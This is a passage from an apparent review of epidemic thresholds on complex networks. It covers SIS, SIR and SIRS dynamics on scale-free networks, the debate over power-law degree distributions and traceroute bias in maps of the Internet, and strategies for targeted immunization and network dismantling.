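Two groups objected that activity around a hub is not an epidemic. Goltsev and colleagues pointed out that for γ above 2.5, the pattern belonging to Λ1 is concentrated on the hub and its neighbours, so just above 1/Λ1 the infected share of the network would shrink toward zero as the network grows. A true epidemic would need a λ close to the mean-field threshold. Lee and colleagues argued that each hub eventually loses the infection, and that hubs can reinfect one another only if they are linked. Where hubs are far apart, the infection would die out, though slowly.

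Boguñá, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2013), in *Nature of the epidemic threshold for the susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics in networks*, replied that an infection can travel between hubs through a chain of ordinary nodes, so the hubs do not need to be linked directly. In their estimate, each intermediate node passes the infection on with probability λ/(1 + λ), which is 1/11 at λ = 0.1. A chain of six links then carries the infection to its far end about once in 1.6 million infectious periods. By the star calculation, a hub with 1,000 neighbours usually loses the infection long before that, while one with 3,000 keeps it for billions of periods.

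More generally, the time an infection survives around a hub grows exponentially with the hub's degree, while the time it takes to reach another hub grows exponentially with the distance between them. Distances in most random networks grow like ln N. On a large enough network, the infection therefore survives at one hub long enough to reach another if the largest degree grows faster than ln N, as it does for every power law. Simulations at γ = 3.5 and γ = 4 agreed well with the threshold calculated in this way. Boguñá and colleagues also explain an exception that Lee and colleagues had found, an artificial network with γ of about 3.6 and a threshold above zero. Distances in that network grow as a power of N, which is too fast for the infection to spread from hub to hub.

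The dispute continued in *Solving the Dynamic Correlation Problem of the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible Model on Networks* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2016), which presents a theory that includes correlations between infected neighbours. The theory gives a threshold of ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩), which stays above zero for γ above 3. Its predictions of prevalence matched simulations on networks of 100,000 nodes, including some at γ = 4.5.

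This claim contradicts the theorem if it is about infinite networks, but it may well be right for networks of that size. With γ = 4.5 and at least three links per node, the largest hub in a network of 100,000 nodes has only about 80 links. At λ = 0.2, which is below Cai and colleagues' threshold of about 0.31, an infection around such a hub has roughly a one-in-five chance of dying out each time the hub recovers, so it dies out far too soon to reach other hubs. The next table shows how large a network has to be before its largest hub has enough links to sustain an infection with λ = 0.1 for a long time.

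| Links of the largest hub | Nodes needed, γ = 3.5 | Nodes needed, γ = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 million | 700 million |
| 3,000 | 32 million | 32 billion |

The zero threshold could thus matter on a very large computer network with γ = 3.5, but it has little practical meaning at γ = 4.5.

Later theorems replaced the dividing line at γ = 3 with one based on how rare large degrees are. An SIS infection has a threshold above zero if large degrees are exponentially rare, as on an Erdős–Rényi network. If they are more common, the threshold is zero, including for every power law with γ above 2. Lam and Nguyen (2026), in *Supercriticality of Epidemics on Random Networks*, credit this result to Huang and Durrett and to Bhamidi, Nam, Nguyen and Sly.

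The theorems also show that 1/Λ1 can be misleading. The largest degree of an Erdős–Rényi network grows without limit, though extremely slowly, so 1/Λ1 goes to zero. The threshold stays above zero, contrary to what Castellano and Pastor-Satorras concluded, because the hubs are too small to sustain an infection until it reaches another hub.

These results assume that links are fixed. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras thought the vanishing threshold was of limited interest for real diseases, because people change their contacts over short periods, which makes mean-field theory more accurate. St-Onge, Young and colleagues (2017), in *Susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics on the rewired configuration model*, studied intermediate cases, in which links rewire at a finite rate. Their approximate analysis still gives a threshold that vanishes as the largest degree grows, however fast the links rewire.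 Changing contacts therefore may not restore a threshold in an infinite network, but the analysis does not settle how much they matter in a finite one.

### Why SIR infections keep their threshold

Under SIR, a hub is infected at most once. It may infect many neighbours, but none of them can reinfect it, so the infection dies out in the star formed by the hub and its neighbours after a single burst. The infection can spread widely only if it keeps branching into new parts of the network, and the percolation argument gives the correct condition for this. Chatterjee and Durrett explain that the SIR threshold on a random power-law network is zero if γ is 3 or less and above zero otherwise.

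Castellano and Pastor-Satorras checked this with simulations at γ = 4.5 on networks of three sizes. The eigenvalue formula predicted that the threshold would fall from 0.112 to 0.057 as the networks grew, but the simulated threshold stayed close to the mean-field value of 0.31. For SIR infections, 1/Λ1 is therefore a lower limit on the threshold and can be far below it.

### Temporary immunity

Immunity to many infections wears off. In the SIRS model (susceptible–infected–recovered–susceptible), a recovered node loses its immunity and becomes susceptible again at rate α. If α is zero, this is the SIR model, and if α is infinite, it is the SIS model.

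Even brief immunity greatly shortens the survival of an infection on a single star. Suppose a hub has 10,000 leaves, λ is 0.1, and 500 leaves are infected when the hub recovers. While the hub is immune, the leaves can neither reinfect it nor catch the infection again, so the number of infected leaves falls from 500 to ten in about four infectious periods. With only about ten left, the infection is at serious risk of dying out. If immunity lasts one infectious period on average, the hub stays immune for that long about one time in 50. Under SIS, the chance that all 500 leaves would recover without reinfecting the hub is less than one in 10^20. Friedrich and colleagues proved in 2024 that the survival time of an SIRS infection on a star grows only as a power of the number of leaves, however high λ is.

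Two papers prove that temporary immunity does not restore a threshold when γ is above 3, although physicists had inferred from simulations and approximations that it does. *Waning Immunity Fails to Restore a Positive Epidemic Threshold on Power-Law Networks* (He, Dhara and Mukherjee, 2026) covers every γ above 2, and *The effects of individual versus community-influenced isolation on SIS epidemic persistence* (Chatterjee, Sivakoff and Wascher, 2026) covers γ above 3. For any fixed λ and α above zero, both prove a survival time of at least exp(N^(1−δ)), as Chatterjee and Durrett did for SIS.

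Both proofs replace the single star with a star of stars, a central node whose neighbours include many hubs, each with many leaves of its own. While the centre is immune, the hubs around it hold the infection independently, each for a limited time. There are so many hubs that some almost certainly still have it when the centre becomes susceptible again. The centre then catches it and passes it back to hubs that have lost it. A star of stars with 1,000 hubs and 1,000 leaves per hub has about a million nodes, so simulations could miss the effect.

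Lam and Nguyen prove the stronger result that, for γ between 2 and 3, the survival time is exponential in N itself. On these networks, the high-degree nodes are linked directly and densely enough to sustain the infection together.

Göbel, Klodt and Krejca (2026), in *Reemergence of the Epidemic Threshold in SIRS Infections on Connected Stars*, study how few stars can keep an infection going for a long time when their hubs are connected, even if only in a chain. A fixed number of stars is not enough, because all the hubs can be immune at once for long enough to end the infection. About (ln N)² stars, or roughly 190 in a network of a million nodes, are enough if each has a number of leaves that grows as a power of N and λ is above a bound that shrinks as the network grows. The expected survival time is then at least of the order of N^(ln N), which grows faster than any fixed power of N.

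They show that three standard models of networks with γ between 2 and 3 contain such groups of stars. How low λ can be for the infection to survive on these stars depends on how fast immunity wears off, but an older bound, from the network's dense core, does not. On hyperbolic random networks, one of the three models, connected stars give the lower of the two bounds when γ is above 2 + 1/√(2α + 1). This value is 2.58 if immunity lasts as long as the infection on average, and 2.91 if it lasts ten times as long. Longer immunity therefore makes stars less able to sustain the infection, relative to a dense core.

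Chatterjee and colleagues also found that a threshold returns if healthy nodes isolate their infected neighbours. Across each link between a healthy and an infected node, infection then occurs at rate λ and isolation at some other rate. If isolation is faster, the number of infected nodes tends to fall on any network, however large its hubs, and the infection dies out within a time proportional to N. An infected hub with many healthy neighbours can be isolated by any of them, so this response is strongest where the infection would otherwise persist. If infected nodes instead isolate themselves at a constant rate, the infection persists for every λ, much as it does under SIRS.

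The last table gives the thresholds on infinitely large random networks. For SIS and SIRS, the threshold separates short survival from survival that is at least nearly exponential in N. For SIR, it separates small outbreaks from those that reach a fixed share of all nodes. The SIRS entry in the last column follows from the SIS one because immunity can only block infections.

| Model | γ above 2 and up to 3 | γ above 3 | Large degrees exponentially rare |
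|---|---|---|---|
| SIS, mean-field theory (links constantly reshuffled) | Zero | Above zero | Above zero |
| SIS, fixed network | Zero | Zero | Above zero |
| SIRS, fixed network | Zero | Zero | Above zero |
| SIR, fixed network | Zero | Above zero | Above zero |

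## Are real networks uneven enough for the result to apply?

The zero thresholds in the last two sections occur in infinite networks with no limit on hub size. Researchers disagree about how many real networks resemble these, and some of the best-known evidence, from maps of the Internet, was partly an artifact of how people made the maps. A network without a power-law degree distribution can still have a low threshold, but ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ must be much larger than ⟨k⟩. The threshold also depends on how the links are arranged and how many of them a hub can use.

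### The dispute over power laws

Holme (2019) writes in *Rare and everywhere* that in the early years, researchers typically plotted degrees on logarithmic axes and called the result a power law if the plot looked straight enough. In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) applied formal tests to 928 networks, most of them biological, social or technological. They fitted a power law to the upper tail of each degree distribution, checked whether the power law could plausibly have produced the data, and compared it with four alternatives.

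A power law was plausible in 29% of the networks. Only 10% also had at least 50 nodes in the tail, an exponent between 2 and 3, and no alternative that fitted better. The log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the degree follows a bell curve, fitted better than the power law in 48% of networks and worse in 12%. Even the exponential distribution, which produces no large hubs, fitted better than the power law in 41% of networks and worse in 33%.

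These shares depend on which networks are in the collection. Fungal growth networks made up 28% of it, and none of them looked scale-free. Leaving them out raises the 10% share to 13%. The type of network matters more, since 28% of technological networks met the stricter conditions but no social network did.

Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-free Networks Well Done*, objected that nobody should expect a pure power law from noisy real processes. Even preferential attachment produces degrees that follow a power law only at the high end. They therefore allowed any distribution whose tail approaches a power law, and estimated γ by three methods. Of 35 undirected networks with at least 1,000 nodes, 49% had a γ below 5 by all three methods, and 29% had a γ below 3. The second group includes a map of the Internet's autonomous systems, which are separately run networks such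 as those of Internet providers.

Voitalov and colleagues also argue that no test can settle the matter, because their definition concerns the limit of infinitely large degrees and allows a distribution to take any shape at finite degrees. This weakens their own classification too, since an estimate of γ below 3 cannot show that ⟨k²⟩ would keep growing as the network grew.

In *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019), Serafino, Cimini and colleagues tried to study growth indirectly. They drew random subnetworks containing a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the nodes, and checked whether all the degree distributions fell on one curve after rescaling, as they should if only network size limits the hubs' degrees. Of 185 networks, 27% passed a strict version of the test, another 23% passed a looser one, and half failed. About three-quarters of the computer networks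 passed at least the looser version, compared with 31% of social networks and 17% of infrastructure networks. But artificial networks with a sufficiently wide log-normal degree distribution also passed, so the test cannot reliably distinguish them from scale-free networks.

The estimated exponents also depend on which nodes are counted as the tail. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, fitted 3,440 degree sequences from Broido and Clauset's collection. Degrees are whole numbers, so many nodes can tie at the degree where the tail begins, and the estimate depends on how many of the tied nodes the fit includes. In 9.9% of the fits, that choice alone could move γ from one side of 3 to the other. For one network of physics co-authors, γ came out at about 4 or about 7, depending on how large a tail Wang allowed.

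### False hubs in maps of the Internet

All these tests take the recorded links as correct, which is a large assumption for the Internet. No central authority holds a map of its routers, so researchers infer one with traceroute, a program that lists the addresses a packet passes through on the way to its destination. Running it from one computer to many destinations and merging the routes gives roughly a tree of shortest paths.

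Such a tree leaves out many links, especially those of routers far from the source. Many routes pass through the routers near the source, so most of their links appear, but a distant router often appears with only the link by which the route arrived. Achlioptas, Kempe and colleagues proved in *On the Bias of Traceroute Sampling* that this can make an even network look scale-free. If every node has exactly ten links, then by their formula a map made from a single source shows 71% of nodes with one link, 9% with two, 5% with three, and only 1.4% with all ten. For larger true degrees, the apparent distribution approaches a power law with an exponent of 1. Clauset and Moore derived the same pattern for Erdős–Rényi networks in *Traceroute sampling makes random graphs appear to have power law degree distributions*.

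This bias cannot give a node more links than it has, so the false power law in the example stops at ten links. Its exponent is also well below the 2 to 3 that researchers usually report for the Internet. Because the false map omits four-fifths of the links, it overestimates the mean-field threshold, rather than underestimating it as one might expect, giving 0.24 instead of the true network's 0.1. Sampling can also distort real power laws. *Why Mapping the Internet is Hard* shows that traceroute samples them well only if the average degree is close to 2.

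A different error makes hubs appear where none exist. Willinger, Alderson and Doyle explain in *Mathematics and the Internet* that some providers use technologies that hide the physical equipment inside their networks. Traceroute then records direct connections between routers that may be a continent apart, and a whole network can look like one highly connected node. A router also has a separate address for each connection, so it appears as several routers if researchers fail to match the addresses.

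Willinger and colleagues add an engineering argument. A router can process only so many packets per second, so the more connections it has, the less traffic each can carry. It would therefore make little sense to put a hub with very many connections in the core of the Internet, where traffic is heaviest. They conclude that the scale-free model of the router network is a myth. Their case is strong, and it is a reason to be cautious about the earlier figure for routers, an average of 38 connections at the end of a random link.

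The evidence for autonomous systems does not rest on traceroute alone. *Bias reduction in traceroute sampling* (2007) lists two other sources, a registration database and the routing tables that these systems use to direct traffic. Willinger and colleagues consider the data behind the first power-law claim for autonomous systems inadequate as well. Still, for a later map, Wang's fit gives a γ of 2.1, which agrees with Voitalov and colleagues in putting γ below 3. (Neither map is the network on which a worm spreads, since worms pass between computers that can contact each other.)

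### What a low threshold requires

The mean-field formula uses a network's actual degrees, whatever curve fits them best. The table compares networks of a million nodes with an average of nine links per node. The spread of a log-normal distribution, σ, is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the degree.

| Degree distribution | Largest degree, roughly | ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ | λc |
|---|---|---|---|
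| All nodes equal | 9 | 9 | 0.111 |
| Exponential | 120 | 18 | 0.056 |
| Power law, γ = 2.5, no node above 100 links | 100 | 19 | 0.052 |
| Log-normal, σ = 1 | 630 | 24 | 0.041 |
| Power law, γ = 2.5, no node above 1,000 links | 1,000 | 56 | 0.018 |
| Log-normal, σ = 1.5 | 3,600 | 82 | 0.012 |
| Power law, γ = 2.5, limited only by network size | 30,000 | 300 | 0.0033 |

The wider log-normal has a lower threshold than the power law capped at 1,000 links. Knowing which of the two curves fits a network better is therefore not enough to tell whether its threshold is low. That depends on how spread out the degrees are and how large the largest degrees get. The full power law has a much lower threshold than the rest, so the dispute over which curve fits matters for claims that the threshold practically vanishes.

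Holme reports that most network scientists already cared more about whether a distribution has a heavy tail than about whether it follows a power law. Broido and Clauset accept that scale-free models can be useful for locating an epidemic threshold when real degrees are merely heavy-tailed, but they doubt any result that needs ⟨k²⟩ to grow without limit. Across 3,662 degree sequences, they found that ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩² varied enormously and did not rise with network size as fast as it would in scale-free networks. Networks with a few hundred nodes often had higher ratios than networks thousands of times larger. Because this compares different systems, it is weak evidence of how any one of them would change as it grew, but it is a good reason not to assume a vanishing threshold.

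The same ratio, ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩², is the factor by which unevenness lowers the mean-field threshold. For the four real networks in the first section, it is 1.4 for the power grid, 2.7 for scientific co-authors, 6.0 for Internet routers and 6.8 for film actors. The reductions are substantial for all but the power grid, but all four thresholds remain well above zero.

For SIS infections on fixed networks, the choice between a power law and a log-normal matters even less. Neither makes large degrees exponentially rare, so the exact threshold of an infinite random network is zero under both. The choice still matters for SIR infections, because ⟨k²⟩ is finite under a log-normal.

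### Which nodes the hubs are linked to

The analysis so far assumes that links join nodes at random, but on the Internet, autonomous systems with many links connect mostly to systems with few. *Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free networks with connectivity correlations* proves that such correlations cannot restore a threshold on a scale-free network in the mean-field SIS model when ⟨k²⟩ is infinite. Some researchers had claimed that strong enough correlations would.

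Correlations do change the threshold of a finite network. *Epidemic spreading in complex networks with degree correlations* relates the threshold to a matrix that records how many links a node of each degree has, on average, to nodes of every other degree. The threshold is 1 divided by that matrix's largest eigenvalue. Take the 100-node example again, with 90 nodes of 2 links and 10 hubs of 20:

| Arrangement of links | λc |
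|---|---|
| Hubs link only to hubs | 0.050 |
| Random | 0.087 |
| Nodes with two links connect only to hubs | 0.141 |
| Even network with the same average degree | 0.263 |

In the first arrangement, the infection can persist among the hubs alone, at a transmission rate too low to sustain it anywhere else. In the third, each hub has 18 links to small nodes and 2 to other hubs. Separating the hubs raises the threshold, but only to about half the even-network value, because the links that don't go to other hubs go to nodes with few links, and those nodes carry the infection from one hub to another.

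### Clusters and chains

The proof about correlations covers networks that are random except for their nodes' degrees and the correlations between the degrees of linked nodes. Real networks are often also clustered, meaning that two neighbours of the same node are likely to be linked to each other.

*Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks* (Eguíluz and Klemm, 2002) simulated SIS infections on highly clustered scale-free networks of 100,000 nodes. In its growth model, each new node links to every member of a small active group and then joins the group, while another member drops out and gains no further links. Members with many links are less likely to drop out, so some become hubs. The infection had a clear threshold above zero on these networks, whereas on a randomly linked scale-free network prevalence declined gradually with no such threshold.

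Clustering alone probably does not explain this. *Percolation and Epidemic Thresholds in Clustered Networks* finds that clustering cannot restore a threshold on random scale-free networks, although it does break them into more fragments. Eguíluz and Klemm's networks are also long chains, since a node can link only to others that were active when it joined. The infection has to spread along the chain, whose length grows in proportion to the number of nodes. The same obstacle kept hubs from reinfecting one another in the artificial network that Lee and colleagues studied.

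In networks other than chains, it is uncertain whether clustering raises or lowers the threshold. In Newman's *Properties of highly clustered networks*, clustering lowers the SIR threshold because the infection has several routes to each person, but it also reduces the total number of people infected. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues cite a model by Miller in which clustering raises the threshold. They note that clustering is hard to separate from degree correlations and other network features, which may explain some of the disagreement.

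Few real networks have both hubs and the long paths of a chain. Eguíluz and Klemm gave the Internet as an example of a clustered scale-free network, but paths across the Internet are short. Road networks have long paths, but an intersection rarely joins more than a handful of roads.

### Hubs that cannot use all their links

A more common exception is a node that has many links but can use only some of them in the time available. *Epidemic spreading and immunization with identical infectivity* models an SIS infection in which every infected node contacts the same number of neighbours, A, in each time step, however many it has.

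An infected node with k links then uses any particular link with probability A/k. The chance that a random link exposes a node to infection was previously Θ = (1/⟨k⟩) Σ kP(k)ρk. Multiplying each term by A/k cancels the k:

Θ = (A/⟨k⟩) Σ P(k)ρk = Aρ/⟨k⟩

While the infection is rare, nodes of degree k become infected at the rate λkΘ. Averaged over all nodes, this is λ⟨k⟩Θ, or λAρ, and recovery proceeds at the rate ρ. The infection grows if λA is above 1, so

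λc = 1/A

The threshold depends on neither ⟨k²⟩ nor the size of the network. Hubs still catch the infection more easily than other nodes, but they no longer pass it to more neighbours, so their number of links enters the calculation once instead of twice. *Epidemic spreading on heterogeneous networks with identical infectivity* finds the same threshold for SIR infections. In its simulations, hubs still tended to be infected first.

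The assumption that a node with three links makes as many contacts as a hub is not very realistic. A simple alternative is to let every node use all its links up to some maximum. If that maximum is 20, the threshold of the full power-law network in the first table rises from 0.0033 to about 0.08, most of the way to the even-network value of 0.111. *Behavior of susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemics on heterogeneous networks with saturation* also finds a threshold above zero when a node's capacity to infect others levels off, even if ⟨k²⟩ is infinite.

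The SIR paper suggests that limited contact describes sexual networks, peer-to-peer file sharing, and marketing by personal recommendation. Limited contact is plausible wherever each contact takes time or effort, though for sexual networks, surveys of partners are a better guide than a model. A program that emails itself to everyone in an address book within seconds has no comparable limit unless the mail system imposes one.

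## How much better is protecting hubs than protecting nodes at random?

A node is immunized when a vaccine, a software patch or removal from the network makes it unable to catch or pass on an infection. Hubs lower the epidemic threshold, so immunizing them should raise it. The mean-field theory predicts how much the threshold rises when hubs are immunized and how much it rises when nodes are immunized at random.

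### Random protection

Suppose a random share g of the nodes are immune. Each link of an infected node then leads to an immune node with probability g, so only a share 1 − g of its links can still produce infections. This has the same effect as lowering the spreading rate from λ to λ(1 − g). The infection dies out once λ(1 − g) falls below λc, which gives a critical share of

gc = 1 − λc/λ

For an infection with λ = 0.25 on an even network with six links per node, λc is 0.167 and the critical share of nodes to immunize at random is one third. On a Barabási–Albert network with the same average degree and a million nodes, λc is 0.048 and the critical share is 81%. On a scale-free network with γ = 2.5 and at least three links per node, the critical share is almost 99%. As a scale-free network grows, λc tends to zero and the critical share tends to 100%, so random immunization would have to reach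 every node on an infinite network.

Random immunization still reduces infection. On an infinite Barabási–Albert network with an average of six links per node, an infection with λ = 0.25 settles at 37% of nodes. If half the nodes are immunized at random, it settles at 12% of the rest, and if three-quarters are, at 0.9% of the rest.

Immunizing enough nodes will stop any infection, however easily it spreads. The review *Percolation on complex networks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) explains that this happens when the remaining nodes no longer form a large connected cluster. Under random immunization, the unprotected share must fall below ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩), which is also the critical transmissibility for SIR infections.

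### Protection in order of degree

Targeted immunization protects nodes in order, from the most links to the fewest. This removes the largest contributions to ⟨k²⟩ and takes links away from the remaining nodes.

Since a share m²/k² of the nodes in a Barabási–Albert network have more than k links, immunizing the top share g protects every node with more than m/√g links. These nodes hold a share √g of all link ends, so the top 1% hold 10%. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated that, for small g, the ratio ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ among the remaining nodes is about (m/2) ln(1/g). The infection dies out if this is less than 1/λ, so the critical share is

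gc ≈ exp(−2/(mλ))

With m = 3 and λ = 0.1, the critical share is 0.13% of the nodes. This share shrinks exponentially as 1/λ rises, so the advantage of targeting hubs over random protection is greatest for weak infections.

The same calculation gives a threshold of about 2/(m ln(1/g)) after immunization, which is the threshold of an unprotected Barabási–Albert network with 1/g nodes. So immunizing the 1% of nodes with the most links has about the same effect on the threshold as shrinking the network to 100 nodes. The table gives mean-field thresholds for networks of a million nodes in which every node has at least three links.

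| Share of nodes immunized | γ = 3, at random | γ = 3, by degree | γ = 2.5, at random | γ = 2.5, by degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 0.1% | 0.048 | 0.096 | 0.0033 | 0.037 |
| 1% | 0.049 | 0.143 | 0.0034 | 0.090 |
| 10% | 0.054 | 0.265 | 0.0037 | 0.26 |

With γ = 2.5, immunizing the 1,000 best-connected nodes in a network of a million raises the threshold elevenfold, while immunizing 1,000 random nodes has almost no effect. Immunizing the top 1% raises the threshold of both networks most of the way to that of an even network with the same average degree (0.167 for the first and 0.111 for the second).

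Protecting hubs also restores a threshold in the exact theory of SIS infections on fixed networks. An infection dies out quickly if λ is below 1/Λ1, and Λ1 cannot exceed the largest degree among the unprotected nodes.

A less strict policy immunizes a larger share of the nodes at higher degrees. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani considered immunizing a share 1 − 1/(λk) of the nodes with k links, which leaves nodes of every degree equally exposed. On a Barabási–Albert network, the share of all nodes immunized is then (mλ)²/3. With m = 3 and λ = 0.1, that is 3% of the nodes, far fewer than under random immunization but over 20 times as many as under strict targeting.

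### Tests on model networks

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani tested these predictions by simulating an SIS infection at λ = 0.25 on networks of 10,000 to a million nodes, with an average of six links per node. They began with half the unprotected nodes infected and averaged the results over at least 100 starting configurations and ten networks of each kind.

On the even network, the infection disappeared when about 38.5% of the nodes were immune, close to the 36% predicted from the network's measured threshold. Choosing the best-connected nodes made no difference there. On the Barabási–Albert network, random immunization reduced prevalence slowly and never eliminated the infection if the network was large enough. Targeted immunization eliminated it when about 16% of the nodes were immune.

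This 16% is more than twice the 7% that the exponential formula gives for λ = 0.25. The formula assumes that g is small, but solving the underlying condition without that assumption raises the prediction only to about 8%. Targeting still worked much better than random immunization, though less well than the theory predicts.

They also ran the simulation on a map of 6,313 autonomous systems on the Internet. Immunizing a quarter of the systems at random cut prevalence by less than half, whereas immunizing the hubs first ended the infection once a very small share of the systems was immune.

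In the 100-node example, 90 nodes have 2 links each and 10 hubs have 20 each. At λ = 0.25, random immunization has to reach 1 − 0.087/0.25, or about 65% of the nodes, to prevent an epidemic. Immunizing eight of the ten hubs is enough, because it raises the threshold from 0.087 to 0.29. Immunizing ten random nodes raises it only to 0.097.

Immunizing all ten hubs breaks up the network. Each remaining node had two links, and 53% of those links led to hubs. A node reached along a surviving link leads to only 0.47 further nodes on average, so chains of connected nodes soon end. A randomly chosen remaining node belongs to a fragment of about three nodes, so no infection can cause a large outbreak, whatever its spreading rate. Breaking up the network by random immunization would require immunizing about 90 nodes.

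Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, had studied the same kind of break-up as a weakness of communication networks. They removed nodes from an even network and a scale-free one, each with 10,000 nodes and an average of four links per node. When they removed the best-connected nodes first, the scale-free network broke apart after losing about 18% of its nodes. It shrank gradually, as single nodes broke off, when they removed nodes at random.

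They reported that the even network breaks apart when about 28% of its nodes are removed, for both kinds of removal. For random removal this figure is much too low. Li and colleagues list a percolation threshold of 1/⟨k⟩ for such a network, which implies that it holds together until 75% of the nodes are gone. An even network is therefore also fairly robust to random losses, and the contrast between the two networks is smaller than it first appeared.

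Real networks depended more on their hubs than the model did. A map of the Internet with 6,209 autonomous systems broke up after losing the best-connected 3%, and a map of Notre Dame's website broke up after losing the best-connected 6.7% of its pages. Food webs, in which links join predators to their prey, depend less on their hubs than these two networks. According to *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, they fall apart after losing about 20% of their species when the best-connected are removed first, compared with a predicted 95% or so when species are removed at random.

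### Rankings other than degree

A node's degree is simple to calculate, but it does not reflect where the node lies in the network or which other nodes are already immune. The second fault is easy to reduce by subtracting the links to immune nodes after each immunization and ranking the remaining nodes again.

Betweenness measures how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes. Each pair of other nodes contributes the share of its shortest paths that pass through the node, and betweenness is the sum of these shares. A node with only two links can have very high betweenness if it is the only connection between two large groups.

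In *Attack vulnerability of complex networks*, Holme, Kim and colleagues compared removing nodes in order of degree with removing them in order of betweenness, with and without recalculating after each removal. Using betweenness did more damage to a network of 2,010 physicists joined by co-authorship. The two did about equal damage to a map of 2,210 autonomous systems, because the nodes with high betweenness were mostly the hubs. Using degree did more damage to an Erdős–Rényi network. Betweenness also takes a lot of computation, since the number of steps in one calculation is proportional to the number of nodes times the number of links, and the best version repeats the calculation after every removal.

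The k-core ranking identifies nodes in a densely connected centre. One removes all nodes with a single link, and repeats this until no such nodes remain. The same procedure with two links removes the next layer, and so on. The nodes that last longest form the core. Kitsak, Gallos and colleagues (2010), in *Identifying influential spreaders in complex networks*, simulated outbreaks from single nodes in four social networks, including one of 3.4 million LiveJournal users and one of Swedish hospital patients. A node's layer predicted the size of the outbreak better than its degree did, because many hubs lay at the edge of the network, where their infections did not travel far.

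But a good starting point for an outbreak is not necessarily a good node to immunize. Many paths lead out of a dense core, so an infection can easily get around one immune node there. Kitsak and colleagues found that ranking nodes by degree worked better than ranking them by k-core when an outbreak began at several nodes at once, because the top nodes by k-core lie close together and infect the same people. On randomly joined networks, the two rankings are nearly the same.

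Collective influence combines a node's degree with the degrees of nodes a short distance away. *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation* (Morone and Makse, 2015) derived it from the problem of breaking up a network with as few removals as possible. A node with k links scores (k − 1) times the sum of (kj − 1) over all nodes j at a chosen distance. At distance one, a node with four links to nodes of degree 50 scores 3 × 4 × 49 = 588, while a node with 20 links to nodes of degree 2 scores 19 × 20 × 1 = 380. The method removes the node with the highest score, recalculates the other scores, and repeats.

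Breaking up a network of Twitter users took about 50% more removals when nodes were ranked by degree or k-core than when they were ranked by collective influence. Morone and Makse attribute this partly to the hubs' links to one another, which make removing all the hubs wasteful. Ranking by collective influence also required fewer immunizations in a contact network built from the phone calls of 14 million people in Mexico. Their theory applies to networks with few short loops, and they expect it to work less well where such loops are common.

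Later methods remove nodes to break the network's loops, because a network without loops is a set of trees, which a few more removals can cut into small pieces. One of them, CoreHD, repeatedly strips off dead-end branches and removes the best-connected node from what is left. Ahluwalia and Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *Collective-Influence-Guided Feedback-Vertex-Set Selection for Network Dismantling*, built a loop-breaking method to test which of its steps matter. On Erdős–Rényi networks, its best version removed 19.1% of the nodes, compared with 19.3% for CoreHD. Choosing nodes within loops by collective influence worked no better than choosing them by degree on one family of artificial networks, and worse on the other. Loop-breaking methods were competitive only on networks with few links per node.

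Graph partitioning chooses which nodes to immunize so that the network splits into fragments of about equal size. Equal sizes matter because the infection may start anywhere. If it infects everyone in the fragment where it starts, splitting 1,000 nodes into two halves limits the average outbreak to 500, but splitting them into 900 and 100 limits it only to 820. Li and colleagues report that partitioning needs fewer doses than targeting by degree for the same protection. Partitioning suits a campaign whose supply is fixed in advance because, as *Inverse targeting* (2011) points out, the best nodes for a small supply may be the wrong choice if more doses arrive later.

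Eigenvalue reduction tries to raise the SIS threshold, 1/Λ1, by finding the set of nodes whose removal lowers Λ1 the most. For a star with 10,000 leaves, removing the hub lowers Λ1 from 100 to zero, while removing a leaf lowers it to 99.995. Finding the best set is computationally hard on large networks. Netshield, a widely used shortcut, favours nodes with large entries in the eigenvector for Λ1, but lowers a set's score when two of its nodes are linked. *Network node immunization* (Avena, Gaudillière and colleagues, 2026) improves on Netshield's choices with a random search that favours well-connected nodes lying far apart and needs a similar amount of computation. Eigenvalue reduction is the natural approach for an infection that persists through reinfection, but a lower Λ1 does not guarantee a smaller SIR outbreak.

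Since about 2020, researchers have also trained neural networks to choose the nodes. FINDER learns by trial and error on small artificial networks and is then applied to large real ones. MIND, the method in *Learning Network Dismantling Without Handcrafted Inputs* (2025), learns in a similar way but without using measures such as degree as inputs. It broke one social network into small components by removing 7% of the nodes.

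In the broadest comparison so far, learned methods did not consistently beat the strong conventional ones. *NetBreaker* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 methods, 12 of which were learned methods such as FINDER and MIND, on 185 real networks of up to 1.69 million nodes. The main task was to reduce the largest connected cluster to a tenth of the network. Ahluwalia and Mukhopadhyay add that a learned method may fail on a network unlike those it was trained on, and that it provides no way to check beforehand how similar the network is.

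According to Ahluwalia and Mukhopadhyay, the leading methods often differ by only one or two percentage points. On a network with large hubs, the gap between targeted and random immunization is far larger. Recalculated degree is therefore a sensible default unless the network has clear communities or its hubs are mostly linked to one another.

### When targeting fails

All these rankings need a map of the network. Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues (2007), in *Improving immunization strategies*, call targeting by degree unrealistic for practical use, because it requires complete knowledge of the best-connected nodes. (One can reach many hubs without a map by immunizing random neighbours of random nodes.)

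Missing even a few hubs can remove much of the benefit of protecting them. On the million-node network with γ = 2.5, immunizing the top 1% raises the threshold from 0.0033 to 0.090. If the campaign misses one in ten of those nodes at random, the threshold reaches only about 0.025. With γ = 3, the threshold falls less, from 0.143 to 0.119. On an infinite network with γ of 3 or less, missing any fixed share of the hubs at random leaves ⟨k²⟩ infinite and the mean-field threshold at zero. Immunizing false hubs, like those in some maps of the Internet, wastes doses.

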